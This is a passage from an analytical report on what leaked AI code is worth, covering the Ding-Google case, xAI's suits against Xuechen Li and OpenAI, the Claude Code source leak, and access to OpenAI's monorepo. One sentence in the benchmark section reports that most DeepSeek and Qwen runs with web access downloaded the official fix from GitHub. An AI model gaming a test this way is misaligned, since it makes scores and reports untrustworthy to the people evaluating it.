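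By contrast, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, describes Zhisuan as having developed a software platform to help train AI models. The story gives no details of the platform, and the indictment mentions only a proposal to develop one. The judge's finding is much stronger evidence because it rests on a full trial.

American sanctions don't show that anyone gained from the files either. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department as saying that Zhisuan had "engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, which could describe a company that took part in theft without benefiting from it. MiraclePlus denies that it invested in Zhisuan,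 although the indictment describes an agreement that Ding signed on November 20, 2023, giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company in return for capital. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

Ding's failure to build anything is weak evidence that the files were worthless, because he would probably have failed whether they held public knowledge, engineering that works only at Google, or valuable ideas that would work elsewhere. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time, and only 47 days passed between the investment agreement and the FBI's search of Ding's house on January 6, 2024. Documents about running ten thousand chips help a company only once it has a great many chips, and there is no sign that Zhisuan had them.

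A company that already had a large cluster would have been a much better test of whether the documents help a competitor, especially with Ding there to explain them. Some of the prospective customers listed in his Beijing presentation may have had one, including Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer company. Google cut off his access on December 29, 2023, nine days before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

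## xAI's codebase: the lawsuits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Ding copied descriptions of Google's machines, and his startup apparently had few machines to try them on. xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, has accused one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, of taking something much closer to a training codebase. It says he uploaded its entire source code to a personal account in July 2025, while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had the chips and staff to use the code. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, as KQED reported, but the court cases began under the old name.

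### What xAI alleges

xAI sued Li on August 28, 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, helped train Grok, and had access to parts of every layer of the company's technology. On July 25, 2025, he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. The same day, xAI says, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, after renaming and compressing them, and deleted logs to hide what he had done. He resigned three days later. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI that would start on August 19.

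xAI noticed the copying on August 11, in a routine review of security logs. It says that Li admitted it in two meetings that week, with his lawyer present, and wrote out a statement by hand. He then agreed to let investigators search his accounts, but xAI couldn't open the most important one because he had changed the password on the day it confronted him. His lawyer said he didn't remember the new one.

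On September 24, 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. It said one of them, the engineer Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to his own device before leaving. It accused another, a finance executive, of taking its "secret sauce" for building data centers quickly, according to Courthouse News.

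*xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specializes in trade secrets, describes the longer complaint that xAI filed in October. xAI now listed Grok's full source code and design, including its training and fine-tuning processes, the way it splits text into tokens, and its safety tuning. It also listed the layout of the clusters that run its finished models, its methods for cabling, powering and cooling data centers, and business information such as supplier prices. Much of this isn't part of a training codebase. Some of it may also be easier to apply at another company, since a faster way to wire a data center doesn't depend on which model is trained there.

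### What xAI said the code was worth

In its complaint against Li, xAI said that a competitor such as OpenAI could use the stolen secrets to skip years of engineering work and save "billions in R&D dollars." Its main reason was that it had spent billions of dollars developing its technology, but a rival's savings could be far smaller. OpenAI had already trained several generations of models with its own code, so it would have saved only the cost of working out what xAI knew and it didn't.

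xAI's claim that its code could save a competitor years is hard to reconcile with its own history. In the same complaint, xAI said it had entered the market in November 2023 and built arguably the most advanced model in the world in about two years. If a new company could write the whole codebase that fast, reading it is unlikely to have saved an established competitor years, unless xAI was adding up the working time of many engineers. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3's training code are much lower. He thought it could have saved EleutherAI's volunteers at most six months, even though they had far less to start from than OpenAI did in 2025.

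Grok's quality may also depend a lot on computation, which nobody could copy along with the files. Epoch AI thinks xAI used a very large amount of it for Grok 4.

xAI made one more specific claim, that its way of allocating GPUs when running its models was more efficient than its competitors'. An efficiency gain new to a leading developer is the kind of thing Cottier thought could matter even to the strongest companies. But this one concerns running finished models, and xAI's description gives no figure for the gain.

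### What Li and OpenAI answered

Li has denied wrongdoing (Konduparty, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the handwritten admission that xAI describes. No court has ruled on which account is right. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that at a hearing on September 2, 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it would force Li to give evidence against himself in a possible criminal case.

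Judge Rita Lin, who handled both lawsuits, signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that day. It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination, and barred him from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that all its confidential information was deleted. OpenAI later withdrew its job offer.

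OpenAI argued that it had never received anything. In its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), it pointed out that Li had never worked there. xAI had emphasized a link to a "cloud storage location" that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li the day before he uploaded the code. OpenAI said the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and it later filed the recruiter's emails to show this, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Fires Back*. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded the code to his personal account but did not allege that he sent it to OpenAI. xAI also suspected that Li had shown OpenAI secret material in an interview presentation, which OpenAI said never happened.

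OpenAI's answer about Fraiture also relied on xAI's account that he deleted the code from his device before starting his new job. That would protect OpenAI from a claim that it had used the files, although Fraiture would still remember what he had worked on.

OpenAI's lawyers went further and wrote that the company "does not need or want" anyone's trade secrets, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk's xAI Filed Secrets Suit to 'Bully' Ex-Workers* (2025). Neither this statement nor xAI's claim about billions of dollars is good evidence of the code's value, since xAI had a reason to overstate it and OpenAI had a reason to understate it.

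### Two dismissals

Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI on February 24, 2026. At that stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her central point: "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation." Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, disclosing it or using it. Lin found no facts in the complaint suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged the copying, or that anyone had used the files after joining OpenAI. She reasoned that if a new employee's possession of old files were enough, any company that hired someone who had taken files from a previous job would be at risk of liability.

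The claims about the other employees were weaker. Two had kept work chats on their own devices. One tried and failed to open an xAI document about data center optimization after starting at OpenAI. Two more had simply changed jobs. Lin thought xAI might have a case against a couple of the individuals, but they weren't defendants in this case.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint and refused its request for six months to look for more evidence. The amended complaint, filed in March, focused on how OpenAI had recruited Li. On June 15 Lin dismissed it too, without letting xAI amend it again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she wrote that xAI was treating "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking a candidate about past projects, as attempts to obtain secrets.

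heise online's *AI secrets* gives more of her reasoning. xAI had found slides that Li made, the first of which carried the words "confidential material," and one of its employees thought later slides contained trade secrets. But xAI didn't allege that Li had shown the slides to OpenAI. Even if he had, the label could have referred to the confidentiality agreement he signed with OpenAI during the hiring process, or to internal information that was not a trade secret. Lin added that passively receiving a secret is not a violation under the act.

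On July 13, xAI gave notice that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The act allows this only when someone has brought a claim in bad faith. In August, xAI replied that it had sued on evidence that former employees had taken confidential information (Clough, 2026, *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*). On September 30, Lin refused the request, ruling that the claims had fallen short but were not objectively specious (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*).

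The separate lawsuit against Li and an FBI investigation were both ongoing in June 2026, according to heise online. Of the two lawsuits, only the one against Li might still lead a court to examine the files.

### How the law asks whether code is valuable

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if it has actual or potential economic value because it is secret. It must not be generally known to people who could profit from it, or "readily ascertainable through proper means" by them. Much of any training codebase would not qualify. For example, a company can't claim a standard transformer definition as a secret, because a competitor can download one. If the public-knowledge view were right about a whole codebase, its owner would have almost nothing to protect as a trade secret.

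The legal question is close to the difference between T₀ and T₁, as the Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) shows. Comet makes components for chipmaking machines. In 2018 three of its senior engineers moved to XP Power, a competitor, and took thousands of confidential files with them. Within nine days they delivered complete designs and a development plan for new products. A jury awarded Comet $20 million in compensation and another $20 million in punitive damages.

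On July 14, 2026, the appeals court ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove that the information was easy to obtain lawfully, but under the federal act Comet had to prove that it was not. The instructions defined information as easy to obtain if a person could discover, develop or reverse-engineer it "without significant difficulty, effort, or expense." Comet had argued at trial that it did not matter whether XP could have found the information some other way, which the appeals judges called quite wrong. So what a recipient could have done without the theft also matters in law, even if the recipient never tried it.

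The law sets only a minimum, though, so a setting that would take a rival two months of experiments to find is probably protected, and so is one that would take five years. The Ninth Circuit also stressed that information can be secret without being useful. If xAI had proved that its code contained trade secrets, it would have shown that the code had some value to someone, but not that it was worth billions of dollars.

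A court gets closer to measuring the benefit when it sets damages. XP had not yet released a product based on the files, so Comet asked for the research and development costs that XP had avoided by stealing the designs. Those avoided costs are the money equivalent of the time and computation that a leak might save. The jury awarded $5 million for one secret, $15 million for another, and nothing for a third that it also found XP had misappropriated. The new trial may change all of these figures, but the method would suit a training codebase well. In xAI's case, which ended long before that point, experts would have had to estimate what OpenAI would have spent to learn the same things itself.

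### Why it is hard to prove that code shaped a model

If xAI had survived the motion to dismiss, it would have had to show that OpenAI used the code, and the usual ways of showing this work badly for language models.

Copied software often shows evidence of the copying. In 2015 a California court let Autodesk, which makes design software, proceed with claims against a competitor, ZWCAD. Autodesk alleged that ZWCAD's products had the same quirks and bugs as its own, and that only wholesale copying could explain the match. Two teams solving the same problem may well write similar code, but they are very unlikely to make the same long list of mistakes. Autodesk could also find the bugs without seeing ZWCAD's code, because they show up when customers run the program.

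Customers see only a finished model's answers, and the model's weights contain none of the code used to train it. If an OpenAI engineer had read in Grok's code that a certain learning-rate schedule worked at full scale, and had used it, OpenAI's next model might have been slightly better or cheaper to train. Nobody outside the company could have traced the improvement to that one setting. Even OpenAI's engineers would have needed to train a second model without it to be sure.

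The closest thing to a copied bug is probably a fault in training data, like the one that left K2-Horizon's models looking for a "/workspace" folder. A thief who reused the same pipeline could have produced a model with the same behavior, which anyone could observe by testing it. This would still be weak evidence, because a company that trained its model on K2-Horizon's answers might reproduce the behavior without ever seeing the code.

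Unusually fast development is another common clue that a company used a rival's code. In a 2019 case over self-driving cars, WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of taking its source code to a new company, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them had left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time, and the judge granted an early injunction. The position of AllRide's radar also helped WeRide's case. AllRide had mounted it at the front center of the roof, as WeRide did and most competitors did not, and the expert said that WeRide's code would only be useful with the radar there.

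Fast progress is much weaker evidence of theft among AI developers, who regularly catch up with each other within weeks or months without stealing anything. The DAPO team did this with part of DeepSeek's R1 work. A sudden improvement in ChatGPT in late 2025 could have come from new chips, new data, a published paper or OpenAI's own research. To make the argument that worked for WeRide, xAI would have had to find an improvement that OpenAI could not have made on its own in the time it had.

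The lawyer Sarah Tishler, writing for Beck Reed Riden, doubts that a plaintiff could show which stolen file led to which ability, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that they don't fully understand how their models work. This matters for measuring the benefit, but less for proving use. A developer's code repository, experiment records and internal messages would show whether engineers had copied something. But a plaintiff normally sees such records only after a judge has let the case proceed, and must first allege facts that suggest use. Engineers who remember one useful number from a file and type it into their own configuration might also leave no record of copying it.

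### A test that never took place

The case is poor evidence about the value of leaked training code because no court examined whether the code helped anyone. Lin's rulings did not depend on whether xAI's files contained anything beyond public knowledge, or on how much computing they could have saved OpenAI.

Li's planned move to OpenAI could have tested the lock-in view, which implies that code is useful mainly to the people who wrote it. He had helped build Grok, and OpenAI was an established rival with its own clusters. If the view is right, he should have been able to do more there with the files than an equally good engineer could without them. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so he never made the move. Fraiture did join OpenAI, but xAI itself says he no longer had the code when he started.

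The law also makes leaked code less useful to a company that a rival can sue. The trial judge in Comet's case ordered XP to stop using the secrets, quarantine the files and let outsiders audit its compliance, though the appeal has undone that order for now. A developer that let stolen code into a codebase it uses for every model would risk having to remove it under similar supervision. That risk belongs in T₁, and for OpenAI it could easily have outweighed a few weeks saved on experiments. So OpenAI may well have meant it when it said it didn't want xAI's secrets, even if some of them would have been useful. A state-backed laboratory outside the reach of American courts would have much less reason to refuse them.

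## Claude Code: the accidental publication of an agent program in March 2026

Outsiders have never seen xAI's code, but anyone could read the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, after Anthropic accidentally published it on March 31, 2026. It isn't training code, so the leak is only indirect evidence of what a stolen training codebase is worth. But outsiders can compare Claude Code with its competitors, and one developer used AI to rewrite its core in another language overnight. That rewrite is directly relevant to the lock-in view.

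### What Anthropic published

Developers install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies that keep their code private normally upload only a scrambled version that computers can run but people can hardly read. With version 2.1.88, Anthropic also uploaded a source map, a debugging file of roughly 60 megabytes that links the scrambled version to the original (PiunikaWeb, 2026). The file pointed to a zip archive of the full source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The security researcher Chaofan Shou soon found it. The Hacker News (2026) reported a total of nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of TypeScript, a programming language.

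Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said no customer data or credentials had been exposed. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the team had done one of the few manual steps in the release process incorrectly, according to Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language*. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

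*Inside Claude Code*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that people had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed the package. Anthropic then sent copyright notices to GitHub, which hosted most of the copies. GitHub disabled a whole network of more than 8,100 repositories because Anthropic claimed that most copies in it infringed as much as the original. Anthropic later narrowed its request to 96 copies and adaptations, saying that its first request had reached more accounts than it intended, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Leak Leaves Anthropic Fighting to Protect Its Edge* (2026).

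The law firm Venable notes in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* that wide disclosure can end trade-secret protection. Competitors therefore had much less legal reason to avoid reading Claude Code than OpenAI had to avoid xAI's files, although copying the code could still infringe copyright.

### An agent harness is not training code

Claude Code is an agent harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, using the leaked copy for Claude Code. All eleven work in roughly the same way. The harness sends the model a task, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file or run a test. If the harness allows the action, it carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes. The harness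 also has to choose what to keep when the conversation grows longer than the model can read at once.

The model runs on Anthropic's servers, and the leak did not include its weights, data pipeline, hyperparameters or distributed training software. However, Axios reported that the files exposed internal data on model performance, and a security researcher told Nolan that they pointed to an unreleased model called Capybara, which could read longer texts. Knowing how well a model performs may help a competitor plan, but it doesn't show them how to train one.

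The one real connection between harness code and training is that developers teach models to use tools by having them practice inside a harness, and the models can become dependent on it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. A developer might therefore want Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions for its own post-training. It didn't need the leak to get them, because Claude Code sends them to the model at every step. Liu and Han ran the program with two Qwen models on their own machines, and anyone who does the same can record what the program sends.

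### Which ideas were new

The table compares the main design ideas in the leaked code with what outsiders could already find. Most of the comparisons come from Barbaste and colleagues, who studied eight programs in April 2026 and eleven in July.

| Design idea | Where else it appeared |
|---|---|
| A loop of model requests and tool use | All eleven programs, and earlier research papers |
| Finding code by matching text, without a searchable index of meanings | All eleven programs |
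| Summarizing long conversations to save space | Nine of the eleven programs |
| Hooks (commands that run at set moments), skills (folders of instructions) and project notes | Visible to users, who write them |
| Remote control from a phone or browser | Already available to users |
| Loading a tool's full description only when the model needs it | Only Claude Code in April |
| Reviewing past sessions to improve later ones, which the code calls "dreaming" | Anthropic had built it but not released it |
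| An assistant that keeps working while the user is idle | Anthropic had built it but not released it |

Anthropic had also explained much of its thinking in four engineering articles between December 2024 and September 2025, where it recommended simple hand-written loops, a small number of well-described tools, and looking up files only when needed. According to Axios, outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code.

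Anyone could download and study two finished agent programs larger than Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which both companies developed in public. In April, Codex had about 621,000 lines of code and Gemini CLI about 568,000. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) fits a single reference architecture to these two and three other open-source harnesses. The general design was therefore public before the leak.

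The leaked code still contained smaller choices that a competitor could use immediately. For example, Claude Code runs several tools at once only if each tool's author has marked it as safe to run in parallel. File searches are marked safe but edits aren't, so the program saves time on reading without letting two edits collide. Rules like this play the same role in a harness as the one-line training secrets do in the portable-insight view.

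### What rivals changed afterwards

Because Barbaste and colleagues kept their April copies, they could see what rival programs added over the next three months. Codex adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hook events and added a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source agent, adopted Claude Code's plugin format. These changes make it easier for customers to switch. They copy things that users can see on their own computers, so competitors could have made all of them without the leak.

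Some of the other changes are harder to explain. Codex began loading tool descriptions on demand and added a model that reviews risky actions before they run. In April, only Claude Code had either feature. Codex also gained a memory system in which a background agent collects lessons from earlier sessions, much like the "dreaming" feature that Anthropic had not released. OpenHands began dividing its prompt into fixed and changing parts, as Claude Code does, so that the model's server can reuse its work on the fixed part.

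The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI drew on the leak. OpenAI may have started this work earlier, or arrived at the same ideas from the same problems. Codex's code is public, so the dates of its changes could rule out the leak as the source of any feature that OpenAI began before March 31. Hermes, another open-source agent, records some of its borrowings in code comments. Barbaste and colleagues list four programs from those comments: OpenCode, Codex, OpenClaw and Goose, all open source.

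The leaked copy also went out of date quickly. By July, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206, and the researchers warn that it had changed considerably since the leak. They think a new feature now gives a harness an advantage for only weeks. The general structure of these programs changes much more slowly, but it was already public.

### The "blueprint" claims

The day after the leak, PYMNTS called it a major setback and wrote that competitors now had a detailed map of a product that had taken Anthropic years to build. eWeek made a similar claim in its headline, *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*. Axios was more cautious, describing the leak as "a free engineering education" for competitors that wouldn't sink Anthropic. These were predictions, since nobody could have built much from the code by then.

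There is no public sign that Anthropic lost customers because of the leak. Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, before the leak, according to PYMNTS, and in July Barbaste and colleagues still described it as the reference that others copy. Market share would be a poor test of the leak's effect, because new models came out throughout the year and customers choose a model along with the program.

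Tests that run the same model in different harnesses are more useful. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. Claude Code had the lowest average pass rate, 42.9%, and OpenClaw the highest, 45.2%. The models' averages varied much more, from 18.8% to 62.5%. The lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, but OpenClaw beat the next harness by only a hundredth of a point.

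In ShellBench, Claude Code was the best harness for five models and the worst for five others, including all three of OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra passed 55.4% of attempts in Claude Code and at least 62.4% in every other harness. If OpenAI had copied the whole design, its own models would probably have done worse, because the design is tied to a family of models, as other code can be tied to a cluster.

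Liu and Han tested seven models on programming, the job Claude Code was made for. They ran the models in three harnesses, the programs that let a model use tools: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool. No harness was consistently best. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about 13% of the results, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 95.1% with Claude Code and 93.1% with mini-SWE-agent.

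These tests took place after the leak, but copying the leaked code can't explain the score of mini-SWE-agent, which uses almost none of Claude Code's designs and still came within about two points of it on Anthropic's own model. Most of a harness's half-million lines seem to do little to help the model finish programming tasks. Barbaste and colleagues think they mostly serve safety, cost, recovery from errors and ease of use, which customers care about and these benchmarks hardly measure. A rival could have gained something in these areas. On cost, for example, Liu and Han found that one model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

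Other tests disagree about how much the harness matters. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the choice of harness changed scores by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and by 39.2 points for a Qwen model. OpenCode, which anyone can download, had the best average score. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test on long AI research tasks, the best scores for each of three models differed by at most 0.035 between Claude Code, OpenCode, and the harness from the model's own developer. Either way, the open programs were good enough that a competitor had little need for Anthropic's.

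In May, Google announced a closed-source successor to its open-source harness, Gemini CLI, and in June it ended the old program's service for ordinary consumers. This suggests Google sees some value in keeping harness code private, though it could also have been simplifying its products.

### A rewrite overnight

Within hours of the leak, Sigrid Jin, a student developer from South Korea, rebuilt the core of Claude Code in Python. He used oh-my-codex, a tool for coordinating AI agents, and published the result as Claw Code before sunrise, according to Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*. His version included the command line and the code for querying the model, running tools and handling sessions. Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore* notes that it left out much of the rest. Anthropic sent takedown notices against copies of the original but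 not against the rewrite.

Claw Code collected more than 100,000 stars on GitHub in a day, according to the law firm Bean Kinney. A star is a kind of bookmark, so the count measures interest, not quality. The benchmarks above don't include Claw Code, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to the original.

Jin called his project a clean-room rewrite. Traditionally, one team reads the original program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program. People disagree about whether an AI rewrite counts as clean-room. The same dispute arose in 2026 over chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's encoding, after an AI rewrite of it appeared under the same package name. The programmer Simon Willison leaned towards considering that rewrite legitimate, but found the arguments on both sides credible.

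The value of leaked code depends more on the speed than on the legal status. The lock-in view depends on the effort needed to understand somebody else's software and fit it to one's own systems. A team that had to read 512,000 unfamiliar lines by hand might well decide to write its own program. If AI agents can do much of the reading and rewriting overnight, that effort falls, and so does T₁, the time the recipient needs with the leak.

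SWE-bench Verified, the main test that Liu and Han used, measures how well agents handle unfamiliar software by having them fix real problems in open-source projects. Human reviewers judged that 45 of its tasks would take a person more than an hour. Working in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of those in each of three runs, and 422 of the 447 easier ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, solved between 20 and 27 of the hard tasks, depending on the harness. Even a developer without access to the leading American models could therefore get substantial help with unfamiliar code.

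These scores probably overstate what agents could do with stolen code. The projects are public, so the models may have seen them in training. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han threw out those runs and cut off the network. The tasks are also repairs to a working program, which is much easier than moving a whole training system to different chips.

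### What AI agents change for training code

Claw Code was an easier case than a training codebase would be. It was a port from one programming language to another, and it runs on an ordinary laptop, so a developer can see within minutes whether it works. Training code can run without errors and still produce a worse model. For example, the text of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper gives a learning rate that is wrong by a factor of ten, and a program using that rate would start normally.

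If a rival stole the software that ByteDance uses to recover from hardware failures, an agent could replace the parts that depend on ByteDance's job launcher and storage, probably in days. The rival would then need a large cluster to test the result, because many of the failures appear only when thousands of GPUs work together. Agents reduce the labor in this kind of work much more than they reduce the machine time.

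Porting the software doesn't provide the training data either, and an agent can't recover private data from the code that processes it. It also can't tell from the code alone which results will hold at full scale. The K2 team had to train many small models to predict which data mix would suit a larger one. An agent could have launched those runs, but someone would still have had to decide which ones were worth the money and pay for the GPUs.

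AI agents also reduce T₀, the time the recipient would need without a leak. With today's agents, EleutherAI's volunteers could have written their software much faster from published papers and Megatron-LM, so GPT-3's code would probably have saved them less than the two months Cottier estimated. Faster porting therefore doesn't necessarily make a leak more valuable, because the time it saves can shrink when independent development also gets faster.

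The gap should shrink most for routine engineering and least for facts that someone had to discover by experiment, such as a clip ratio or a data mix that works at full scale. Agents could make those facts easier to steal, since they can search a very large codebase for settings that differ from public practice. This would help a less experienced team more than a close rival, whose engineers might recognize an unusual setting themselves. The less experienced team would still need its own training runs to learn whether an unusual setting was a discovery or a mistake.

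## OpenAI's main code repository and the value of short algorithmic secrets

Claude Code's source showed almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds most of the company's code, probably does contain training methods. Three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security company, gained access to it in July 2026 and made the incident public in September. They stopped after opening one harmless change request, as Plumb reported in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026). The request would have added their team's name to a documentation file, and OpenAI didn't accept it.

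Accounts differ slightly on what the researchers read. Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading source code. According to a Wall Street Journal story in Mint, they could read files and stopped once they realized that the data was sensitive. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. A code change normally shows the lines it alters, so the researchers may have seen a little code. No account suggests that anyone copied the repository or that a competitor learned anything from it. The incident therefore doesn't show how much the code would help a rival, but it led people who know the repository to describe it.

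### What the repository holds

People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo is a large store of the company's algorithmic secrets, but they didn't think it held the model weights. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI had kept most of its code there, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones they didn't work on (Reuters, via NDTV).

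OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. Both descriptions could be right, since OpenAI may keep its newest projects behind extra controls while the monorepo still holds training code that many teams share. The five people were partly describing past practice, and one of them agreed that OpenAI had since restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI also had a reason to play down the loss so soon after a break-in.

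The monorepo's size used to give it some protection, and its complexity may have put some attackers off, but AI agents can now search that much code. Someone who copied all of it would still get the training methods mixed in with product code and internal tools.

### Secrets outside the code

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum used by OpenAI's employees and took details about the design of its AI systems, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker apparently did not get training data, algorithms or results. Reuters later reported that the details concerned GPT-4, and OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. OpenAI thought the hacker was a private individual without government ties. Such a person would have had no means of training a model with the stolen details.

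In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said it had accessed Anthropic's Slack messages and meeting transcripts, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or weights.

Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral and Anthropic each had an interest in their own version. Cathedral sells security services, so an alarming report is good advertising for it, while Anthropic accused it of exaggerating. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post and thought they were serious.

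Both cases show that a company can lose some of its insights even if its code stays safe, though neither shows that a rival gained anything. A chat message may also include information that the code leaves out, such as how much a change helped.

### The case for a large advantage

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

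Amodei didn't say whether the $100 million was the cost of finding a secret, the value of the computation it saves or the revenue it brings in. If he meant the computation saved, the figure is quite believable. He said in the same conversation that the industry was getting to models that cost $1 billion or more to train. On a $1 billion run, a technique with a compute multiplier of only 1.11 cuts the computation by 10% and saves $100 million.

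*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how small such secrets are. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development speeds up sharply and China steals a leading American model. Romeo Dean imagines ranking everything a leading company learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of text. He counts taking 1 kilobyte of that, roughly 170 words, as a successful theft. The model's weights are about 2 terabytes, two billion times larger than that 1 kilobyte. Dean also estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

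Dean assumed these sizes, since no outsider has ever ranked a laboratory's secrets. They are good evidence that the secrets would be easy to carry away, as RAND's experts also thought, but a small secret can be worthless. His monthly measure implies that someone who copies a codebase once gets much less than someone with a continuing source inside the company.

Published algorithmic advances give better evidence that a short secret can be very valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate the value of DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data, which RAND also used as an example. For a notable model of typical size in 2023, they estimate that switching from the older rule to Chinchilla was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computation. The gain grows with the size of the run, and the largest runs that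 year used far more computation. Even at 3.7, a developer who learned the rule before a $500 million run would have needed only 27% of the computation and saved about $365 million. The researchers warn that the gain may have been smaller, because it is unclear which developers were following the older rule.

The estimated gains from post-training are even larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, lists gains of 5 to 30 times for individual post-training techniques, and about 10 times for the change to reasoning models on tests of science and mathematics. A competitor that had learned OpenAI's method for training o1 a year before the model's release could have gained a very large advantage.

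Such a technique may matter most to a developer that can't buy enough chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI. For smaller companies like these two, stealing a technique that reduces the computing needed for training partly makes up for the shortage of chips.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that a rival steals one technique with a compute multiplier of 1.3, so the rival needs 1/1.3, or 77%, of the computation to get the same result. Call the multiplier m, and let D be the number of months the field takes to halve the computation needed for a given result.

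Months of average progress = log₂(m) × D

Money saved on a run = cost of the run × (1 − 1/m)

RAND cites a D of eight months for 2012 to 2023. With that value, the technique equals log₂(1.3) × 8, or about three months of average progress. It saves a rival about $115 million on a $500 million run. The rival could instead spend the full $500 million and get a model as good as one from a $650 million run without the technique.

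A multiplier of 1.3 is plausible for a single good idea. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, such as the optimizer or normalization method. Most changes had multipliers below 1.5, and none reached 2.

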